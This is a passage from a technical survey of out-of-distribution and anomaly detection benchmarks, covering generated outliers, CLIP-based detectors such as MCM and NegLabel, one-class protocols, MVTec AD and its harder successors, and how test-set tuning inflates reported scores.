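For logits of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 1% at a temperature of 1, and 52%, 29% and 19% at a temperature of 5. As the temperature grows, the probabilities approach the uniform target of 33% each. *AOE* proves that, under certain conditions, the best finite temperature reduces the differences less than the uniform target does. This explains how the method avoids an excessive reduction, but measuring how much that matters in practice requires tests on new outliers.

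### Generated outliers

Generating outliers avoids the need for an auxiliary dataset. In an early example from 2017, Lee, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator alongside the classifier to produce images near the boundary of the known classes. They tuned both networks separately for each set of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with its default settings and a single CIFAR-10 classifier for all the test sets. The generated images raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but also raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on Tiny Images then raised AUROC to 97.2% and lowered FPR95 to 11.8%.

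Later methods mostly generate features instead of pictures. VOS fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws artificial outliers from its sparse edge. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares it with outlier exposure in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as label them. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, as the test outliers, VOS had an AUROC of 88.70%, and outlier exposure with real photographs from OpenImages had 90.18%. The researchers removed any overlap between OpenImages and PASCAL-VOC. Overlap between OpenImages and COCO would give outlier exposure an unfair advantage.

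In Zhang and colleagues' tests, VOS gained little over MSP. Its AUROC on near outliers was 87.70% for CIFAR-10, 80.93% for CIFAR-100 and 82.51% for ImageNet-200, each within a point of MSP. Its largest gain was on far outliers for CIFAR-100, where it reached 81.32%, compared with 77.76% for MSP. Outlier exposure with TIN-597 achieved almost the same result as VOS there.

NPOS generates outliers using distances to neighbouring features, without assuming that features follow a Gaussian distribution. On ImageNet-200 it reached 94.49% on far outliers, more than five points above outlier exposure, but only 79.40% on near ones, more than five points below it. The generated outliers may not be responsible for either difference, because NPOS also trains the network without the usual final classification layer. CIDER, which also trains without that layer but generates no outliers, scored about four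 points lower than NPOS on far outliers (90.66%) and about one point higher on near ones (80.58%).

More recent papers still treat the choice of outliers as an unsolved problem. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that generating varied, representative outliers that are distinct from the known classes is a key challenge. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial outlier features from those of ID images. It argues that even carefully chosen real outliers may miss the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection requires, and that making the classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy on the known classes.

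Generated features cannot reveal the source of a test dataset, as training on TIN-597 may for Tiny ImageNet. But they come from the classifier's existing representation. If that representation places a new kind of animal among the known classes, features sampled outside those classes will not represent that animal.

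## Testing pretrained and vision-language models

Even without outlier exposure, a classifier may have been trained on outliers by accident. Many current classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on hundreds of millions of web images. Those images probably include many of the classes that a benchmark labels unknown, in which case the test no longer measures how the classifier responds to new classes.

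SSB-hard is a clear case because its 980 classes come from ImageNet-21K. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21K labels before its final training on ImageNet-1K, so it had probably learned to name the SSB-hard classes before it was tested on them as outliers. Its best FPR95 on the cleaned SSB-hard sample was still 24.0%, so the exposure did not make the test easy. We can't tell how much it helped without a comparison network that never saw those classes.

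### Pretrained transformers on CIFAR

In 2021, Fort and colleagues used pretraining to raise the best AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96%. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100 and applied the Mahalanobis distance to its features. MSP reached 92% on the same network, so most of the gain did not depend on the choice of score.

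Large-scale pretraining may improve out-of-distribution detection by making a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts. Prior exposure could also explain the improvement, since ImageNet-21K contains plenty of dogs, cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Testing a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K with CIFAR-10 can't separate the two explanations.

Another method uses a few labelled outliers to train a small classifier on the network's features. The classifier has one output for each known class and one for each outlier class, and the outlier images are repeated until the classes are about equally large. With one outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class, each of the ten images is used 500 times. The detector then adds up the probabilities of the known classes, and a low sum indicates an outlier.

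| Known classes | Outliers | AUROC, no outlier images | One per class | Ten per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The labelled images and the test outliers share classes, so the last two columns measure how quickly the system learns to recognise outliers from those classes. This is still useful for a team that keeps receiving the same kinds of unwanted image, which is one of the uses Fort and colleagues had in mind.

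### Familiar outliers can be harder

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found that whether hidden exposure improves a detector's result depends on the pretraining method. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. For familiar outliers, they used held-out ImageNet photographs from up to 30 classes, excluding classes that overlap with those in CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC of MSP. SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels.

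| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 outliers | ImageNet outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The three transformers are within three points of each other on CIFAR-10 outliers but up to 34 points apart on the ImageNet photographs. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features spread out. Pretraining with labels pulls the images of each class together, so a familiar outlier class forms a compact group that tends to stay outside the regions of the known classes. Pretraining without labels scatters the same images, and some land inside those regions.

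CIFAR-10 is counted as unfamiliar because its images are small and blurry, although it shares subjects such as dogs and trucks with ImageNet-1K. The familiar and unfamiliar outlier columns therefore also differ in sharpness and source, so comparing networks within a column is safer than comparing the columns.

The weakness also depends on the detector. DICE, which sets many of the last layer's weights to zero, reached 98.7% on the ImageNet photographs with the labelled ResNet-50 and 96.7% with SwAV, but only 63.7% with MoCo v2. Miyai and colleagues recommend measuring distances between the pretrained features, without using the new last layer.

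### A classifier made of names

CLIP, the vision-language model in most of these tests, learned to match images with text by training on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. To build a classifier, the user only has to write a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each known class. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the known classes.

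Maximum concept matching (MCM), introduced by Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, applies the idea of MSP to these similarities. Let $u_k$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the $k$-th of $K$ known names. With the sign chosen so that a high score indicates an outlier,

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

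The softmax temperature $\tau$ is set to 1. CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for others, so an image that matches one of 1,000 class names gets a top probability of only 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it matched all the names equally. The top probability can still rank images well. At this temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the gap between an image's highest similarity and its average similarity.

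Using the highest similarity without a softmax works much worse than using it with one. On ImageNet-1K with the four MOS outlier sets, removing the softmax raised the average FPR95 from 42.7% to 69.1%. This is the opposite of the result for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where the maximum logit tends to beat MSP.

With a larger CLIP model, MCM had an average AUROC of 91.5%. The energy score reached 93.5% when Ming and colleagues trained a last layer on the same model's features, which is an exception to their claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training.

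Changing the class list while keeping the model and its pretraining data fixed shows how much the list affects the results. With the smaller CLIP model and outliers from the same four collections, MCM's average FPR95 was 0.3% for a list of ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% for 100 and 42.7% for all 1,000. Longer lists leave more room for confusion, and they also include the classes of more supposed outliers.

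### Adding names for other things

MCM compares an image only with the names of the known classes, while negative-label methods also compare it with names of other things. The best-known of these methods is NegLabel, from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The best Fi-ImageNet-1k result used this detector. NegLabel divides the image's similarity to each name by 0.01, takes the exponential, and computes the known classes' share of the total. A low share indicates an outlier.

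Dividing by such a small number means a name only matters if its similarity is close to the highest one. Suppose the known names are "husky", "malamute" and "truck", and a photograph of a fox has similarities to them of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.10. Adding only the name "fox", with a similarity of 0.30, reduces the known names' share to 0.3%. Adding only "sandwich" instead, with a similarity of 0.12, leaves their share above 99.999%.

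Jiang and colleagues choose the added names in three steps.

1. Collect nouns and adjectives from WordNet.
2. Measure how far each word's vector is from the known names. To keep a few unusual classes from deciding the result, skip the closest 5% of the known names and use the distance to the next one.
3. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest distances.

They then split the added names into 100 groups, compute the score with each group and average the scores, which limits the effect of any name that happens to fit an ID image.

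They justify using so many names by treating each one as a weak yes-or-no test. Suppose an added name matches an ID image 1% of the time and an outlier 2% of the time. With 100 names, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, and chance easily hides the difference. With 10,000 names, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14. This assumes that the names are independent, which fails as more are added because many words mean similar things. In their tests, increasing the number of names from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the average FPR95 from 25.4% to 31.7%.

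On the four MOS outlier sets, NegLabel's average FPR95 is 25.4%, compared with 43.9% for MCM on the same CLIP model. The result depends heavily on the source of the words. Random WordNet words gave 34.7%, and English Wikipedia article titles chosen by NegLabel's rule gave 47.8%, worse than adding no words. The published settings (10,000 words, skipping 5%) are also the ones with the lowest average FPR95 on these four sets, so new outliers would give a fairer estimate.

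The selection rule probably explains part of NegLabel's weakness on near outliers. ImageNet-1K contains more than 100 dog breeds, so the name of an unlisted breed is close to far more than 5% of the known names and is unlikely to be selected. On the mislabelled ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, WordNet names lowered the same CLIP model's FPR95 by only about seven points.

NegLabel also fits one side of the dispute over what a detector should find better than the other, because its score ignores confusion between known classes. It adds up the similarities to all the known names, so an image that fits "husky" and "malamute" equally well still looks normal, whereas MCM gives it a lower top probability. When Jiang and colleagues used the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R as ID images, NegLabel's FPR95 was 20.6% and MCM's was 76.7%. That is an excellent result for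 a user who wants only new classes flagged, but less so for one who wants wrong labels flagged, since confusion between known classes causes many of them.

### When the added names give away the answer

Fort and colleagues had already tried adding names in 2021, but they used the names of the test's own outlier classes. For CLIP, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, this raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. With SVHN as the outliers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

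With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC was 94.68%, exactly the same as in the other direction. The two results must match because the score uses both lists of class names, so exchanging the known and unknown classes only reverses the score. The detector sorts images between the two lists and doesn't treat either one as unknown. Ming and colleagues object that a list of outlier names is typically not available. This is true for most applications, although a shop that sells shoes may know that people also upload pictures of socks.

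A reasonable rule is that the test outliers should not be used to choose the added names, because that leaks information. Copying the outlier set's class names breaks this rule, and so does trying several word lists, or several lengths of one list, and keeping whichever does best on the test. A list chosen using only the known names, as in NegLabel, is fair even if it contains an outlier's name, because a user could compile the same list.

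Taking candidate words from WordNet can give a detector an advantage on outlier sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet's classes also come from WordNet, so the candidate words include the name of practically every outlier class in those sets. They may not include the names of the objects in users' photographs. Testers could measure the advantage by deleting the exact names of the outlier classes from the list and running the detector again.

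### Benchmarks that include these models

OpenOOD v1.5 compares three ImageNet-1K classifiers with the same transformer architecture: an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, zero-shot CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on a large image collection without labels. DINOv2 can't classify images from class names alone, so Zhang and colleagues used it with a pretrained last layer from its public code repository. The comparison covers only MSP and the maximum logit because most other detectors don't work with zero-shot CLIP.

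CLIP did substantially better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers, whether or not the ID data included shifted images, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in accuracy and in every detection test. Miyai and colleagues reported poor results for label-free pretraining, but they compared methods on the same pretraining images. DINOv2 differed from the ordinary classifier in its pretraining method and also used far more images, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

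Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models are promising, but want to see better detectors designed for CLIP before judging it. The comparison is also limited because OpenOOD allows pretraining data to include the test outliers' classes, though it forbids auxiliary outliers from those classes. DINOv2's lead may therefore come from better features, pretraining on the outlier classes, or both.

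Of the 2026 benchmarks, Fi-ImageNet-1k suits vision-language models particularly well because every outlier has a verified name. Rozumnyi and colleagues could therefore measure how much adding a perfect list of names would help, which isn't possible with a benchmark that only marks images as OOD.

CLIP can also help organise a benchmark. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance between each outlier set and the known classes in CLIP's feature space, then sorted the sets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN was mid for CIFAR classifiers and far for a Tiny ImageNet classifier. The order of the sets was largely the same across three versions of CLIP, except when the distance relied on class names. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers. Using the same groups to test CLIP itself would be partly circular, because the groups are defined by distance in the same features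 that the detector has to use.

### Two ways to deal with hidden exposure

One solution is to keep the OOD test classes out of the pretraining data. OpenOOD already applies this rule to auxiliary outliers. If the rule covers all training data, the test still measures how a classifier responds to classes it has not seen.

Fort and colleagues also tested a pretrained model on bacterial DNA sequences instead of images. The known data came from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on sequences from the known classes and from other classes discovered in between. The Mahalanobis distance then reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Part of the gain may come from the change of architecture, but none of it can come from exposure to the outlier classes, because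 they were not in the pretraining data.

Keeping test classes out of the pretraining data is laborious for images. With ImageNet-21K, a tester can remove the overlapping classes and pretrain again. With 400 million web images, somebody would have to find every picture that shows a test class, including those where it appears in the background and the caption doesn't mention it. It is more practical to collect outliers that are newer than the pretraining images, such as photographs of recently released products, though new cars, for example, still look much like old ones.

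Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the class list that the user supplies, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. If the list contains only dog breeds, a cat is an outlier even though CLIP was pretrained on many images of cats. This definition fits the way people use such models. It also makes what the model learned about cats in pretraining a legitimate advantage, since the same model will be deployed.

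Under the second definition, a good result no longer supports claims about novelty. That definition is right for someone sorting holiday photographs, because any web-trained model will have seen most of the outliers. A hospital that needs to detect a disease nobody has photographed before needs the first definition. Where the pretraining labels are public, as with ImageNet-21K, a tester can serve both users by reporting separate results for outlier classes that are in the pretraining set and those that aren't.

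## One-class and industrial-defect benchmarks

Anomaly detectors only have to distinguish one group of normal images from everything else, so they need no list of classes. Researchers mainly test them on relabelled classification datasets, such as CIFAR-10, or on photographs of damaged products. Published results on both have improved a great deal since 2018, but not all of the improvement comes from better detectors.

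### One normal class and nine anomalous ones

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, used a protocol that many later papers kept. On CIFAR-10 it has four steps.

1. Choose one class, such as horses, as the normal class.
2. Train on its 5,000 training images and no others.
3. Score all 10,000 test images. The 1,000 horses count as normal, and the 9,000 images of other classes count as anomalies.
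4. Compute the AUROC, repeat with each of the other nine classes as the normal one, and average the ten results.

Their detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network $\phi$ with weights $W$ to map all $n$ training images close to a fixed point $c$:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert_F^2$$

The second term keeps the weights of each layer $\ell$ small. The detector score of a test image is its squared distance from $c$.

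A network could minimise the first term by mapping every image to $c$, but it would then detect no anomalies. Ruff and colleagues proved that this can happen if training also adjusts $c$ or if the layers have bias terms. They therefore removed the bias terms and fixed $c$ before training at the mean of the network's initial outputs.

Averaging their per-class results gives these AUROCs:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
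|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| One-class SVM | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% |

The kernel density estimate only measures how close an image's compressed pixel values are to those of the training images. On CIFAR-10 it does as well as Deep SVDD overall. It scores seven points higher than Deep SVDD when frogs are the normal class, probably because, as Ruff and colleagues observe, the frog pictures have similar colours overall. When birds are the normal class, every method scores within three points of chance.

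Ruff and colleagues (2018) tuned the one-class SVM on a tenth of the test images, which they describe as a small supervised advantage. For another setting, they tried two values and reported the better result. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) copied the SVM's 91.3% for MNIST into its own comparison, so that comparison includes the same advantage.

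### What raised the scores

Later methods trained the network on a task that requires it to use the image. In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to recognise which transformation, such as a rotation, they had applied to each image. A network trained on horses learns what an upright horse looks like, so it recognises the rotation of a new horse with more confidence than that of a ship. This confidence serves as the detector score.

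*Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) separated the training task from the score. In most rows of this table, a kernel density estimate rates the network's features instead of the pixels:

| Training task | Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Confidence in the rotation | 86.8% |
| Rotation prediction | Density of the features | 89.3% |
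| Rotation prediction, the paper's version | Density of the features | 91.3% |
| Removing noise from images | Density of the features | 83.5% |
| Contrastive | Density of the features | 89.0% |
| Contrastive, with rotated copies as separate images | Density of the features | 92.4% |

Changing the score alone added 2.5 points. The noise-removal result suggests that rotations do not explain the whole rise from 64.8%. An autoencoder also learns to reproduce images but reached only 59.4% in 2018, so network design and the separate scoring of features probably account for much of the difference.

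The rise also depends on the dataset. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) lists results for both methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. Over the nine classes from T-shirts to bags, Deep SVDD averages 92.0% and Golan and El-Yaniv's method averages 92.9%. These images have no backgrounds and little variety, so a simple description of the normal class works better on them.

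Another approach uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Deep One-Class Classification Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) included such a baseline, a one-class SVM on VGG19 features. This changes the test more than the earlier steps did, because only the final detector trains on a single class. ImageNet's labels cover dogs, trucks and ships, so the hidden exposure that affects pretrained classifiers occurs here too.

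### Labels that the protocol ignores

The one-class protocol turns any labelled dataset into a set of tests without new labelling, but the detector must ignore labels that the tester has. Anyone who needed to separate horses from the other CIFAR-10 classes would train an ordinary classifier on all ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 classifier mislabelled only 5% of the test images.

The choice of anomalies is also unlike most applications, because a detector for cats is tested on as many ships as dogs. If its AUROC is 50% against dogs and 95% against each of the other eight classes, its overall AUROC is 90%, even though it separates cats from dogs no better than chance. A held-out-class test like Ahmed and Courville's at least gives a separate result for each unknown class.

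Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) built *MVTec AD*, a dataset of otherwise normal products with small defects such as scratches, which are the usual problem in a factory. They object to testing with images of another class because these differ greatly from the training images, and a method that detects them may still miss a small defect.

### MVTec AD

MVTec AD contains 5,354 photographs in 15 categories. Ten are objects, such as bottles, screws and toothbrushes, and five are textures, such as leather and wood. The 3,629 training images show no defects. The test set has 467 images of intact products and 1,258 of defective ones, with 73 types of defect, including scratches, dents and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues damaged the products by hand and marked the defective pixels in every test image.

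A tester normally trains a separate model on each category. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still treats the categories as 15 one-class datasets. Some are very small. The toothbrush category has 60 training images, 12 test images of intact toothbrushes and 30 of defective ones.

The defects are more realistic anomalies than images of ships in a set of cat images, but they are unrealistically common. In the test set, 73% of the products are defective, whereas factories try to keep defects to a minimum.

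### Scoring a defect map

Most defect detectors output an anomaly map, which gives every pixel a score. The image-level AUROC uses one number per image, often the highest value in its map. A detector can therefore get a perfect image-level AUROC even if the highest values lie far from the defects.

Pixel-level AUROC measures how often a defective pixel scores higher than a normal one. When defects are tiny, it can be very high even if most of the pixels a detector marks are false alarms. For example, a photograph of a million pixels might contain a scratch that covers 100 of them. If the detector gives its highest scores to a harmless reflection of 10,000 pixels and its next highest to the scratch, the scratch still outscores 99% of the normal pixels, so the AUROC is 99%. But a threshold just low enough to mark the whole scratch also marks the reflection, so 99% of the marked pixels are false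 alarms.

Large defects can also hide small ones. The per-region overlap gives every defect the same weight, whatever its size. If the marked defects are $C_1, \dots, C_N$ and $P_t$ is the set of pixels that score above the threshold $t$, then

$$\text{PRO}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|P_t \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose a product has a 9,900-pixel dent and a 100-pixel hole. A detector ranks every dent pixel above all normal pixels but scores the hole pixels at random. Its pixel-level AUROC is still 99.5%, because the hole makes up only 1% of the defective pixels.

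The area under the per-region overlap curve (AUPRO) combines the overlap at many thresholds. It usually covers only thresholds that mark at most 30% of the normal pixels as defective, and is divided by 0.3 so that a perfect detector gets 100%. Over this range, the overlap is always 1 for the dent and averages 0.15 for the hole, so the AUPRO is 57.5%.

AUPRO does not solve the problem with the reflection, where it is still 96.7% with a false-positive rate limit of 30%. That limit is generous, because marking 30% of a product as defective would be useless in practice. With a limit of 5%, the AUPRO in that example falls to 80%. Readers therefore need to know the limit before comparing two AUPRO figures.

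None of these areas shows whether anyone can find a usable threshold. Bergmann and colleagues set theirs with intact products only. For each category they chose a minimum defect area, then raised the threshold until no marked region on the intact validation images was that large. They tested two autoencoders, which flag whatever they fail to reconstruct. Here are the results for hazelnuts:

| Autoencoder | Pixel-level AUROC | Per-region overlap | Defective hazelnuts flagged |
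|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 97% | 0% | 7% |
| L2, which compares single pixels | 95% | 41% | 84% |

The autoencoder with the higher AUROC missed almost every defective hazelnut. Bergmann and colleagues attribute the misses to the threshold, and they note that a good threshold would often be easier to find with some defective examples.

### Saturation and harder successors

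In 2019, none of the methods tested in the MVTec AD paper did well on every category. A few years later, image-level AUROC on the benchmark was close to its maximum. PatchCore (2022) uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from small patches of the normal training images, then compares each patch of a test image with these stored features. Pretraining is less of a shortcut here than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has classes similar to CIFAR-10's but none for defects such as dents in metal nuts.

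The leaderboard on Codesota's *MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* page lists image-level AUROCs of 99.1% for PatchCore and 99.6% for SimpleNet (2023), which learns to separate normal features from copies with added noise. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) reports that recent results exceed 99.9%.

Such differences can depend on very few photographs. If one defective toothbrush gets a lower anomaly score than all 12 intact ones, the category's score falls by 3.3 points and the average over 15 categories falls by 0.22. Three such toothbrushes would lower the average by more than the 0.5 points between PatchCore and SimpleNet. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the AUPRO scores of leading models often differ by less than a point, which is too little for a meaningful comparison when training involves chance.

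Several newer datasets are harder:

- VisA (2022): 10,821 images in 12 categories, with defects made in a laboratory.
- MVTec LOCO (2022): 3,644 images in five categories. Besides damage, it includes logical anomalies, such as a missing part or a permitted part in the wrong place.
- Real-IAD (2024): 30 categories of objects, with defects made in a laboratory.
- VAD (2024): 5,000 images of one product, with more than 20 types of defect from real production.
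- MVTec AD 2 (2025): over 8,000 images in eight categories, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects.

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight detectors under the same rules. They used 256 × 256 pixel images, fixed the number of training epochs (passes through the training images), and did not use test data to select models. The table gives the image-level AUROC of four of the detectors, two older and two newer. RD4AD trains one network to reproduce another's features, and GLASS trains on artificial defects.

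| Detector | VisA | Real-IAD, eight categories | MVTec LOCO | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (2022) | 90.3% | 91.4% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| RD4AD (2022) | 95.0% | 93.2% | 77.0% | 84.7% |
| SimpleNet (2023) | 90.8% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 69.7% |
| GLASS (2024) | 94.2% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 79.2% |

The highest value in each column is also the highest among all eight detectors. The paper's four figures for PatchCore on LOCO are identical to those it lists for another detector, MMR, so one set may be a copying error.

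SimpleNet slightly outperforms PatchCore on MVTec AD but trails it by 18 points on VAD. Baitieva and colleagues conclude that research has become biased towards MVTec AD. That is likely, but using the same rules for every detector may also have hurt some more than others. Doubling the image width and height raised PatchCore's average AUROC across three datasets from 91.6% to 94.1% but lowered RD4AD's from 90.7% to 82.5%.

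A detector that scores 88% can still be of little use on a production line. Baitieva and colleagues also report the share of good parts that a detector clears when it misses only 2% of the defective ones. On VAD, PatchCore clears 16.5% of the good parts, so people would still have to inspect the rest. The best of the eight detectors clears 27.6%.

Logical anomalies are difficult to detect because every patch of the image may look normal, as when a box lacks one of its screws. To detect the missing screw, the detector needs some information about what belongs in the box.

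Covariate shift causes problems here too, since a detector can mistake a shadow on a good part for a defect. Baitieva and colleagues altered images with blur, noise, shadows and changes in colour or perspective. PatchCore's average AUROC over three datasets fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is below chance. MVTec AD 2 includes lighting changes in its test images to test robustness to such shifts. Heckler-Kram and colleagues reported in 2025 that the average AUPRO of leading methods on that dataset was below 60%.

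A defect-free training set is also hard to obtain. Human inspectors can miss up to a quarter of certain defects, so Baitieva and colleagues replaced some normal training images with defective ones. With 16% of the images replaced, the average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7% for PatchCore and from 80.4% to 68.8% for SimpleNet. They object to calling these methods "unsupervised" because someone has to remove the defective products first.

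### Choosing the training epoch on the test set

A network's AUROC can rise and fall during training, so researchers must decide when to stop, but the training set contains no defects on which to measure detection. Baitieva and colleagues found that many papers stop when the test result is good or report the best epoch.

The choice of when to stop training can matter a great deal. VAD has defective training images, so Baitieva and colleagues could set aside a tenth of the training data for validation and stop training each detector when its validation results were best.

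| Detector | Fixed number of epochs | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| CSFlow | 81.8% after 240 | 84.5% after 65 |
| RD4AD | 84.4% after 200 | 86.6% after 35 |
| SimpleNet | 68.4% after 160 | 82.5% after 12 |

These gains are legitimate because the validation images were separate from the test images. They show how much early stopping based on the test labels could raise a paper's reported scores. They also suggest that training for a fixed number of epochs can favor some methods over others, since it caused much of SimpleNet's poor result on VAD. Even with early stopping, SimpleNet remains more than five points behind PatchCore.

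Using test-set scores to choose among saved versions of a network can also raise the reported AUROC without finding a better model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance shifts each one's test AUROC independently by a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points above the average. Real versions of one network share most of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

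*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured this in detectors for graphs. One analysis repeatedly split the test data into two halves. Choosing the version using one half gave a real improvement of 2.9 AUROC points over the final version on the other half. Choosing it on the same half used for the reported result added another 3.6 points. Even when the labels were shuffled to make them meaningless, the best version beat the last one by 3.8 points. The gains may differ in size for images, but the same mechanism applies wherever the test set is small.

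Some methods leave little room for choosing a favourable epoch. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) tested versions of its model from epoch 100 to 2,000 on MVTec AD. The results rose quickly, then levelled off without a lasting decline, and the paper's standard 2,000 epochs lie on that plateau. The paper published the whole curve, so readers can see that the result does not depend on a lucky epoch.

#### Choosing without labelled defects

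*Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) argues that even a separate validation set reveals too much if it contains the kinds of anomalies that the detector will be tested on. Tuning ODIN on images from the test's outlier dataset has the same problem. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) compares rules for choosing a checkpoint that avoid this problem, such as taking the last epoch or the one with the lowest loss on normal validation images. The lowest-loss rule can select a poor detector, because the network that reconstructs normal images best may also reconstruct defects well.

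*AUCp* (2026) uses unlabelled images instead. It pretends that all of them are abnormal and measures how well the detector separates them from images known to be normal. If a share $\pi$ is really abnormal and the normal images in both groups are alike, the result is

$$\text{AUC}_p = 0.5 + \pi\,(\text{AUC} - 0.5)$$

The version with the highest true AUROC therefore also has the highest $\text{AUC}_p$, apart from sampling error. With 73% abnormal images, as in the MVTec AD test set, true AUROCs of 95% and 90% give $\text{AUC}_p$ values of 82.9% and 79.2%. With 2%, they give 50.9% and 50.8%, a difference that sampling error would easily hide. The method is much easier to use on the benchmark than in a factory with few defects.

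### Hidden labels and one model for every category

The training and validation images in MVTec AD 2 are all free of defects. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, splits the test images into two parts and publishes the defect markings for only one. Researchers must send their results for the other part to an evaluation server, which prevents them from using its labels to choose a training epoch.

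A hidden test set still leaves some room for tuning. Researchers can choose settings on the public part, which shows the same eight kinds of product under varied lighting, so the settings may be tuned to those products' defects. Unless the server limits submissions, they could also submit many versions and keep the best. The test images are public, so a method such as *AUCp* could use them without labels.

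Training one model for all categories addresses a different fault, the use of separate settings for each category. Picking the best epoch for each category means making 15 choices on small test sets. Each choice pushes that category's score upwards, so averaging across categories does not remove the gain. In the example with 20 equally good versions, the average would still rise by about 3.7 points. Picking one epoch for all 15 categories would shrink the gain to about one point, because independent errors would partly cancel.

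*A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection* (2024) compares detectors that have to learn many products at once. After 100 epochs, PatchCore had an image-level AUROC of 100% on bottles, while DRAEM, which learns from artificial defects, had 49.4%. One easy category is weak evidence about the overall ranking, but it shows that some methods may fail in this setting. In 2025, Baitieva and colleagues still considered a shared model worse than a separate model for each product.

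Users also do not always need a shared model. A factory usually knows which product is on the line and can train a detector for it, so separate models are fair if they all follow the same setup rule. Such a rule would remove most of the advantage of tuning each model freely. Baitieva and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with a fixed number of epochs and no cropping to the centre of the image. Such cropping reduces false alarms but also discards any defect near the edge.

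## OpenOOD and the effort to standardize

OOD detection needed common test rules because two papers could report very different results for the same detector if they used different dataset pairs, networks and tuning rules. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern. Yang and colleagues, who created the OpenOOD benchmark, complained that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well. They also considered some tests saturated, because researchers learn little about a detector from a rise from 99.2% to 99.4%.

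### Sixteen dataset pairs without an overall winner

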